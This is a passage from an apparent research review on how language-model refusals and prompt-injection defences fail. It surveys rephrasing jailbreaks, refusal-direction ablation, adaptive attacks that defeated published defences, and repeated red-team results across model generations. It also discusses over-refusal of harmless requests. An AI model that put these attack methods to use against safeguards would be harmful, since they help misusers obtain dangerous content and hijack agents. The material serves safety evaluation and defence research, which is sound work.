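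The experiment also doesn't isolate length as the cause. As a conversation gets longer, the user's pressure builds up, and the text the model reads before each reply contains more of its own earlier concessions. Salmani and Lewis found that the simulated user's messages looked safer as the conversation went on, while the model's replies became less safe. This suggests that the history matters as well as the latest message, although an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue the original aim. Researchers could separate these causes by putting the harmful request at the end of an equally long but harmless conversation. They could also replace the model's earlier concessions with refusals.

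Newer commercial models may behave differently. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports 15 conversations in which an automated attacker had up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker succeeded in four, three of them with its first message. Two of those three messages presented the request as graduate research. The other 11 attacks failed, though the attacking model refused to write some of its messages to Gemini. Fifteen conversations are far too few to settle anything, but in these the initial framing mattered more than persistence.

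### Competing aims and narrow coverage

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why a chatbot that refuses a request may answer a rephrased version, based on experiments with models that included GPT-4 and an early Claude. The first is that chatbots are trained to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that the training to help outweighs the training to refuse. The second is that a model trained on much of the internet learns many more languages, codes and styles than its safety training covers, so it can process requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

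Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider the past-tense gap a case of narrow coverage. Their repair of GPT-3.5 Turbo fits that view, and so does the surplus of orders that Klerings and colleagues found in training data. But we can't predict from coverage alone which gaps will appear. Earlier studies had found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, even though requests in those languages are surely further from English orders than English questions about the past are. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent past and present differently. GPT-5.1's poor results in Hausa show that refusal doesn't always carry over between languages either.

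Competing aims better explain some of the o1 failures. Summaries of those models' reasoning showed that they had detected that a past-tense request might be harmful, but they often answered anyway because the question was historical. They gave the possible harm too little weight. Long conversations may cause similar failures if a model's tendency to accommodate the user gradually outweighs its tendency to refuse.

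### Refusal in the first few words

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave a more mechanical explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Refusals usually begin with a stock apology, and a model that has apologized will usually go on to refuse. Training can therefore produce a safe answer by changing only how the answer begins. Qi and colleagues studied Llama 2 and Gemma chat models and found that safety training had changed their predictions mostly in the first few tokens, so an answer that started differently could continue into harmful detail.

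They trained models on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals, so that the models learn to recover. This made attacks on the opening words less successful, but Klerings and colleagues found that the deeper training did not fix the failures caused by changes of grammar. Learning to switch to a refusal does not help a model that never recognises a reason to refuse.

Stock apologies may also make models refuse more harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on a refusal phrase followed by a reason with models trained on the reason alone. Models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one also helped, but less. Training on the stock phrase seems to encourage a model to connect refusal with superficial features of a request. However, the result does not show that models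 trained on reasons alone resist jailbreaks better.

### One direction inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They subtracted the average activity for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones and treated the difference as a direction. Suppressing activity along that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones.

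If refusal depends on a single direction, that would help explain why it is brittle. A model might contain detailed information about the harm in a request, but if that information affects the answer only through one signal, anything that weakens the signal will weaken refusal. Further training can also remove refusal from models whose weights are public.

Klerings and colleagues used Arditi's direction to find out what contributes to the refusal signal. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, they found an internal feature that responds to imperative verbs. When they strengthened it, the model refused every non-imperative harmful request that it had previously answered. Strengthening random features produced refusals only 18% of the time. When they weakened the imperative feature on plain harmful orders, the model gave harmful answers to only 8% of them. Refusal in this model therefore depended on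 both harm and grammar, so a harmful request phrased as a conditional could fail to trigger it even though a direct order usually would.

The models' recognition of harm did not seem to depend on grammar. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful orders from harmless ones using the internal activity they produced in several models. It was about 70% accurate on orders and on every other grammatical form, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the signal was consistent but not especially clear.

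*ASGuard* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about past-tense requests to Llama 3.1. It traces the failure to components that respond to tense, and argues that the model detects the harm but its refusal mechanism doesn't activate. Its repair adjusts the strength of those components, and the repaired model also did well against other kinds of jailbreak. This kind of repair may address a shared cause of several failures, but researchers had to know about the past-tense attack before they could find the components.

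Later work has also limited the single-direction account of refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a classifier using a model's whole internal state predicted its decision to refuse better than any one direction did, scoring about 0.85 compared with at most 0.73, and concluded that the signal is distributed. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because pushing hard on one direction can control a decision that normally depends on several. But it means developers can't assume that protecting a single direction protects refusal.

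### Training on principles

All these explanations leave room for optimism. If refusal fails because training covered too few forms of a request, developers can train on many more. They can also train a model to reason about the rules before it answers, as OpenAI does with deliberative alignment, so that its response depends less on how the user phrased the question and more on what an answer would enable.

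Early evidence that reasoning helps was mixed. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason about its usage policies, but rephrasing requests in the past tense still worked for 78% of them, though the answers tended to be less specific than GPT-4o's. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested 35 kinds of attack, which succeeded on average 42.5% of the time against reasoning models and 45.5% against comparable models without reasoning. That is a small benefit, but the study didn't test whether training a model to reason specifically about safety rules helps.

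There is also evidence that current models respond to more than a request's surface form. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 265 requests that models had refused, turning each into a harmless request on the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewrites in all four attempts, whereas a model that merely reacted to alarming topics would have refused many of them. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused about equally often whether the stated purpose would benefit others (74.8%) or only the user (76.5%), which suggests that it is not easily swayed by claims of good intentions.

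*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that removing trigger words from plain harmful requests left the refusal rate at 100%. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that such words mattered a great deal in poems. Both can be true if a model recognises harm from several clues at once, because a plain request is still clear without its trigger words, while a poem can obscure the meaning as well.

To find out whether a model has learned the principle, researchers would have to hold out whole forms as well as individual requests. They could train a model on harmful requests in the past tense, in the conditional and in Hausa, then test it on requests written as poems and folktales. The model would improve on the trained forms either way, but it would improve on the poems and folktales only if it had learned to recognise the aim of a request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion held out half their requests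 but tested their repaired model on the form it had trained on, so their experiment can't show which it had learned.

The test should also include harmless requests in each form, to check for over-refusal. A history student's question about an old crime should still get an answer after the past-tense repair. The repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo's needless refusals suggest that it had become more cautious in general, not just better at spotting harm.

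Another measure would be how often each new model fails on a form of request that nobody had studied when its developer trained it. That rate should fall from one generation to the next if training teaches the principle, but stay high if developers are only patching known forms. The available results hint at a fall but can't establish one, because the requests, graders and disguises all differed. In 2024, the first past-tense rewrite worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests, while in 2025 automatically generated poems worked on GPT-5 for 6%. In Said and Sani's test, the newer GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 84% of past-tense requests, more than a year after that weakness became public. It also failed on 54% of the same requests in the present tense, whereas GPT-5 failed on only 1% of the poetry study's prose requests. Refusal may therefore carry over to new forms much better when a request is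 plainly dangerous than when the model was already inclined to answer it.

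## Attackers who adapt to the defence

In most of the rephrasing experiments, researchers picked one disguise, applied it to every request and counted how often the model complied. A real attacker whose poem fails can read the refusal and try something else. Attack success rates are often far higher in tests that allow this, even on the same model.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A developer who tests a model on a published list of attacks can learn from the list what sorts of attack people have tried. Even without training the model on the list, the developer can keep whichever version of the defence does best against it. Attackers can then practise on the finished defence and choose their attacks accordingly. A 1% attack success rate on the list therefore shows how the model handles attacks written for earlier models, and is a poor guide to how it will handle attacks written for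 it.

People who work in computer security have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that research on chatbots has neglected this lesson, even though researchers had already relearned it from work on image classifiers. Researchers kept publishing defences against doctored images at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of known attacks.

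They also point out that overfitting does more damage in security than elsewhere. A model that has partly memorised its training examples can still be useful for most tasks, because new cases tend to resemble old ones. Attackers, however, look for cases that differ from the training examples. Zou makes a similar complaint about standard agent benchmarks, where the forbidden behaviours and the attacks are not adapted to the model being tested.

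### Twelve published defences

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against each one, the researchers used the kinds of attacker they thought most likely to succeed. The attackers included a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search program that revised its earlier attempts, and people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

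The table shows the success rates of the automated attackers. The search program could query the defended model up to 800 times per scenario. The trained attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each case and learned from the results. The filters in the table were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Approach | Defence | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
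| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96–98% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

The tests differ between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them, but training did no better than the other approaches. MetaSecAlign had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded on a fixed benchmark for agents.

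MetaSecAlign is the open model Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so it also allows a before-and-after comparison. The training cut the success rate of one fixed attack template from 35% to 5%. It cut the search program's success rate only from 100% to 96%, though the median successful search took 37 queries instead of 14, a modest increase in the attacker's work. The measured benefit therefore depends on which attack the tester uses and whether they count successes or queries.

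Nasr and colleagues blame the failures on training against attacks generated in advance. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model during training. Even then, they were robust only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's training with GPT‑Red is closer to that method, so the failures of these three defences don't show that it must fail too. But GPT‑5.6 Sol's results follow a similar pattern to the image classifiers'. It improved greatly on GPT‑Red's attacks and hardly at all on Gray Swan's.

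Even the automated attacks missed weaknesses that people found. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, which means that much of the human advantage came from having many people try.

### Learning from failed attempts

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had tested eight defences: three detectors, four changes to the model's input and one form of training. The tests used 100 cases and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Training cut the success rate of ordinary injections against Vicuna from 56% to 12%. But attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than half the time against all eight.

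That is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the researchers trained the model only on attacks it had already resisted. The attackers also had full access to the models' internal workings, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested three commercial models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT‑5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each played both attacker and defender across 21 scenarios, in 945 contests overall. The attacker could read the defender's replies and change its approach, but the defender began each round with no memory of earlier ones.

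In the first round, attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT‑5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising at round 15. The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

Repetition alone could produce much of that increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the scenarios. Every attacker got 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback. The attackers with this information won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none.

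With no wins in 36, the control's true win rate could still be almost 10%. Two of the 13 wins were questionable, because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Even 11 wins against none is too large a gap for chance to explain, so in these scenarios the attackers gained far more from learning than from repetition. Tests on Gray Swan's fixed attacks allow 15 attempts but no learning, so Claude Opus 5's 2.0% failure rate on them doesn't show how it would fare against someone who adapted over the same number of attempts.

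The models also have different weaknesses, which the averages don't show. In a larger repeat test, attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. When the attacker falsely claimed authority to get a research paper accepted, the attack worked on Gemini 26 times out of 60 and never on Opus.

### From research defences to current models

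Nasr and colleagues tested their 12 defences one at a time, and several protected open models that were weaker than the best commercial ones. The underlying model affected how often attacks succeeded. With no added defence, the search program succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 75% of scenarios against GPT‑5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to close that gap.

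In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker still extracted all the planted secrets from three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT‑5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings on. This took no more than ten rounds for Gemini and GPT‑5.4, and longer for Claude.

None of this shows that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan their actions before reading outside text, because an injection would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider move towards designs in which fixed rules outside the model control what an agent can do.

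Google's models have since become harder to attack in the scenarios Nasr and colleagues used. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive attacker against Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same 80 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in six within 25 queries. In the 2025 test, the attacker had succeeded in at least half of the scenarios within 13 queries when Gemini 2.5 Pro had no added defence. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers differed and the newer model had Google's external defences switched on.

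Kurakin and colleagues then built a harder test from 100 new scenarios. The attacker had to make the agent take one specific action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording somebody's blood pressure when the user had asked it to book a tutor. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions so that the model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. A group of AI agents worked together on each attack and shared what they found. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the attack with its external defences off.

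| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Argon resisted far more attacks than its predecessors, even against the strongest attacker. Training may explain much of that improvement, but Argon is also a more capable model than the Flash versions, so the test can't isolate the effect of training. The result is still better evidence of progress than a drop in failures on a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers could adjust to each model.

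The same results show how a model's resistance can decline after release without any change to the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 76% of scenarios when the older Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked it and 34% when Argon did. Google would have recorded no failures for Argon if it had tested the model only with Flash attackers and 150 queries, but attacks on Argon succeeded in a third of the scenarios when the attacker was also Argon and was allowed 320 queries.

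These rates probably overstate how often Argon would do something harmful in ordinary use. A model that records an unwanted blood pressure reading might still refuse to send money to a stranger, and most attackers won't have 320 tries and a team of capable agents. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful action. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack.

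An adaptive attacker's failure can also be misleading, because a stronger attacker may succeed. *PISmith* (2026) tested a smaller version of MetaSecAlign. Search methods averaged between 11% and 21% success per attempt, while an attacker trained by an earlier reinforcement-learning method reached 48%. PISmith's own trained attacker did better still. *RAISED* (2026) introduced another training defence and tried the PISmith attacker on it, but the attacker rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. The paper did not treat this as evidence for its defence, and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks.

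### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and said they were not studying how hard each defence was to break. Their 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign means that a determined expert can usually beat it, but not that an ordinary misuser would. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual measure counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole query budget.

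*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that developers should aim to make attacks require too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than make them impossible. Classical computer security measures a system by its "work factor", the computing effort needed to break it. By this standard, a defence can be worthwhile even if every expert eventually gets through, as long as most would-be attackers give up first. The extra training in MetaSecAlign raised the effort from 14 automated queries to 37, an increase that would hardly deter anyone.

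Some current products do much better. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. The jailbreak had to work on at least 75% of requests in one dangerous subject, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert, and found none that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT‑5.6 Sol.

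Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model, so those two results don't show that an expert would fail. They are more relevant to someone who copies techniques from the internet, which is probably how most ordinary misusers begin. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing products than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. The test also included the products' filters, and Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to several layers of defence, so those results can't be credited to training alone.

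The argument that defences help by making attacks take more effort is weakest when attackers can share their work. If one expert spends weeks finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next user needs almost no effort to use it. Prompt injections can spread the same way, as the reused template in Gray Swan's competition showed. Requiring more effort protects better when attackers must tailor each attack to its target, or when the developer can find and block a shared attack quickly. Where a single success could be catastrophic, as with help to build a biological weapon, the effort required of the most capable attacker matters more than the effort required of a typical one.

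## Independent tests repeated on successive models

Most outside experiments test a model only once. To find out whether safety improves from one model to the next, someone independent of the developers has to repeat the same tests on new releases. The few who do this have found large safety gains for some kinds of harm, but also newer models that were easier to jailbreak than the ones they replaced.

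### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models since November 2023. Its experts pose as attackers, use any method they can find or invent, and record how long each attack takes. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they found a universal jailbreak in every system they attacked. To count as a success, a jailbreak had to draw out forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

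An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests. The Institute attributes the increase to a combination of safety training, live monitoring and quicker repair of reported jailbreaks, so it reflects the defences of the whole product and not just the model's training.

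The 10 minutes also exclude the time spent inventing the first attack. The expert applied a publicly known weakness to the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second. If the public attack took its inventor several hours, the two systems may have been about equally hard to break for someone starting from scratch, and the result would support the claim about known attacks better than the claim about new ones. Fixing the known weakness would still have been useful, because most misusers copy published attacks and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to devise a new one.

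Luck matters too when there is only one search per system. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + r)

For r = 40 this is 1/41, or about 2.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for this pair taken alone. Luck is more plausible if the Institute picked the pair from the many systems it has tested because the contrast was striking.

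A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called the result a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which suggests two versions of one product. The Institute itself describes the models only as two leading systems, so part of the gap may come from a difference between developers.

### Which systems and which requests

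The Institute found large gaps even among recent models. The table shows the expert time needed for a universal jailbreak in each of its comparisons. Some of the times come from the talk by Davies, who leads the team.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
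| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with public weights and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The third comparison helps explain why public reports about jailbreaks conflict. Davies notes that a model can look very robust in its system card while people on social media quickly get it to produce something toxic. Both reports can be accurate because developers put most of their effort into a narrow set of dangerous subjects. Protection is uneven even within a subject, and the Institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

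Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against. The Institute points out that a developer can block a subject more strictly if it has few harmless uses. Few ordinary users need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, but many have good reasons to ask about fraud or manipulation.

Davies's team found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. They compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from an earlier Gray Swan competition. The science scores accounted for just under 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance rose slightly with science scores, but by far less than 40-fold. Some people had expected, when Davies began this work, that smarter models would recognize what an attacker was doing and stop helping. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its safeguards don't keep up, for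 example when it can decode a message that a weaker monitoring program can't.

The gaps between developers have not closed since. In FAR.AI's tests of known techniques, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,000, at least 240 times as much. Finding a jailbreak for Grok that worked for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Some of the techniques that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

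### Later tests by the same team

The jailbreak times the Institute published in 2026 were for hacking requests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with its strongest safeguards so far, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

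The six hours that experts needed for hacking is close to the seven hours they needed for biological misuse in the 2025 comparison. In that year's tests, experts needed only 10 minutes for the non-biological requests they tried on one model. Developers may therefore have extended strong protection from biology to hacking, although the models and requests differ too much to be sure. Experts could still get past the company's protections against hacking, and the same seems to be true of its next model. The security vendor Penligent reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of tests before the launch of GPT-5.6.

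Expert hours are hard to compare over time because the experts also improve. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks each time developers have made progress. If the team is faster in 2026 than it was in 2025, a defence that takes the same number of hours to break is stronger.

The team also automates some of its testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a chatbot at first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The testers then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe. An hour of an expert's time may now include far more attempts than in 2024, but the published times don't show how many.

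### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful aims

The Institute's experts search for one attack that works almost everywhere. An automated study can instead measure how often a model fails across thousands of requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, from privacy violations to child abuse.

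Two attack methods were run in full against all three models. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and develops them for up to three rounds, using the target's replies as a guide. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request only once, for instance by claiming authority, with no reply from the target to guide it. Two of the models were also tested on requests hidden by a set of old, fixed disguises, such as ciphers, encodings and stock role-play.

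| Attack success rate | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Old fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The old disguises almost never worked against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 in about 47,000 attempts on each model. Tree search still succeeded for one in 12 aims against Opus 4.8 and one in 20 against Fable 5. Testing with only the old disguises would have made both models look nearly perfect, which is a common problem with fixed attacks.

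Fable 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, did worse than both. The change from Fable 5 was greatest for persuasion, which takes fewer resources than a full search. Persuasion rarely worked on Fable 5, but it was almost as effective as a full search against Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on its test of plain harmful requests, partly because the newer model refused some requests and then supplied related detail. Franco read a random sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed failures under persuasion and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the forbidden content. In one, the model labelled the request emotional abuse and then listed the tactics as things to recognise.

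### How five judges decided

An automatic judge can misclassify a polite opening as real help. Franco therefore used five AI models from five companies (OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek) to check every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The check eliminated many apparent successes, and for one kind of attack on Opus 4.8 it confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that the first scorer had flagged.

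Google's model was the most lenient judge. It called 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while each of the others called between 58% and 67% harmful. When an answer got four votes out of five, usually every judge except Google's model had called it harmful. Opus 4.8 has the highest failure rate of the three models if one or two votes are enough to count an answer as harmful, but Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required. Fable 5 has a lower rate than both Opus 4.8 and its own successor, Fable 5.1, however many votes are required.

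The panel could remove false alarms but couldn't find harmful answers that the first scorer had missed, so the true rates are probably higher. Franco also didn't have people check a large sample.

A more serious problem is that the attacker changed. A Qwen3 model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer Qwen3.8 model attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates by a similar factor, whereas persuasion became 18 times as successful and tree search less than twice as successful. That argument is not conclusive, because a model that writes better attacks might gain most from persuasion, where it has a single try. Tree search gives a weaker model several chances to recover. The choice of attacker can greatly change the results, as it did in Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models.

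Franco accepts that the size of the reversal is uncertain and defends only its direction. Anthropic's scores on plain requests are useful because they involve no attacking model. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter.

### When a model gives no answer

Much of Fable 5's good result came from attempts in which it returned no text. It returned text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that returned text, tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%), and slightly more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). In these attempts, persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%) or Fable 5.1 (9.5%).

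Franco treats the blanks as refusals to engage, and concludes that Fable 5 wasn't much harder to break by search when it did reply. But a trained refusal normally contains words, so a filter may have produced some of the blanks. The adjusted rates also compare different prompts. If Fable 5 returned blanks for the most obviously dangerous requests, the ones it answered were not a fair sample.

A blank reply is as safe for the public as a refusal, so the unadjusted rates are the right ones for judging risk. The drawback would be blank replies to harmless requests as well. Franco didn't test harmless requests, though Fable 5 almost never refused them in Anthropic's test.

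Franco concludes that all three models remain "reliably breakable". That is too strong if an attacker has one particular aim, because tree search failed on more than nine in ten aims. It is fairer if the attacker would accept any of many harmful outputs. About half of tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, so the models' failures were uncommon but often quick to find.

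### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models form a longer series. Their weights are public, so researchers can test the models alone, without the company's filters. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations released between 2024 and 2026.

Mitra's program kept a grid of attacks, with one cell for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. It repeatedly altered and combined the attacks, tried the results on the model, and kept the best one for each cell. The success rate is the share of attacks in the final grid that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a small Llama model. Mitra also sent each model 400 requests without any search.

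| Model | Parameters | Without search | After search, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to break and Gemma 4 the hardest. Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Even a complete separation between two models would arise by chance 10% of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three put the three highest scores in the same group. The success rate against Gemma 2 also varied widely between runs, from 9.7% to 30.6%.

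The 400 requests sent without search are stronger evidence that Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to about 45 of them and Gemma 2 to about 21, a difference of roughly three standard errors.

Gemma 3 was the first in the series that could read images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its earlier safety training. Gemma 4 also reads images and did better, so adding this ability doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. Other changes in training could explain the pattern equally well, and the models differ in size. The judge's verdicts are also open to doubt, because a larger Llama model agreed with only 74% of a sample of its "harmful" verdicts, and overall the two models agreed on harm only slightly more than chance would predict.

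The first version of Mitra's study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. This gave success rates of 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4, at least twice the later figures. The models ranked in the same order in both versions.

### Attacks that fit one model

Mitra then replayed each grid of attacks on the other three generations. Between 1.4% and 7.9% of the attacks produced a harmful answer. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, while those from a new search against Gemma 4 worked 12.3% of the time. Testing Gemma 4 with only the old attacks would therefore have made it look about five times safer than it was against new ones.

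The lower success of old attacks on later models is weak evidence that Google patched them. Attacks developed against later models also rarely worked on Gemma 1 (4.7% to 7.9%). Google can't have patched Gemma 1 against those attacks, because it released the model in 2024, before they existed. Much of the low carry-over must therefore come from the search, which adjusts each attack to one model, so success would drop to some extent between any two different models.

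In Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, by contrast, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, perhaps because the people who wrote them had found weaknesses that many models share. Gray Swan also replayed only attacks that had already succeeded, whereas most of the attacks in Mitra's grids had failed even on the model they were developed against. But even counting only the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3, at most about 7% can have carried over to Gemma 4.

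### Fewer refusals and milder harm

Reversals between versions can also depend on how much harm counts as a failure. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. Professional red-teamers wrote the prompts, half of which included an image. People rated every answer on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", and marked flat refusals separately. The table shows the share of ratings in each group.

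| Model | Flat refusal | Harmless answer | Mild harm | Moderate harm or worse | Of which extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 76.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 53.4% | 22.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 13.6% |
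| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 30.2% | 7.8% | 30.9% | 12.7% |
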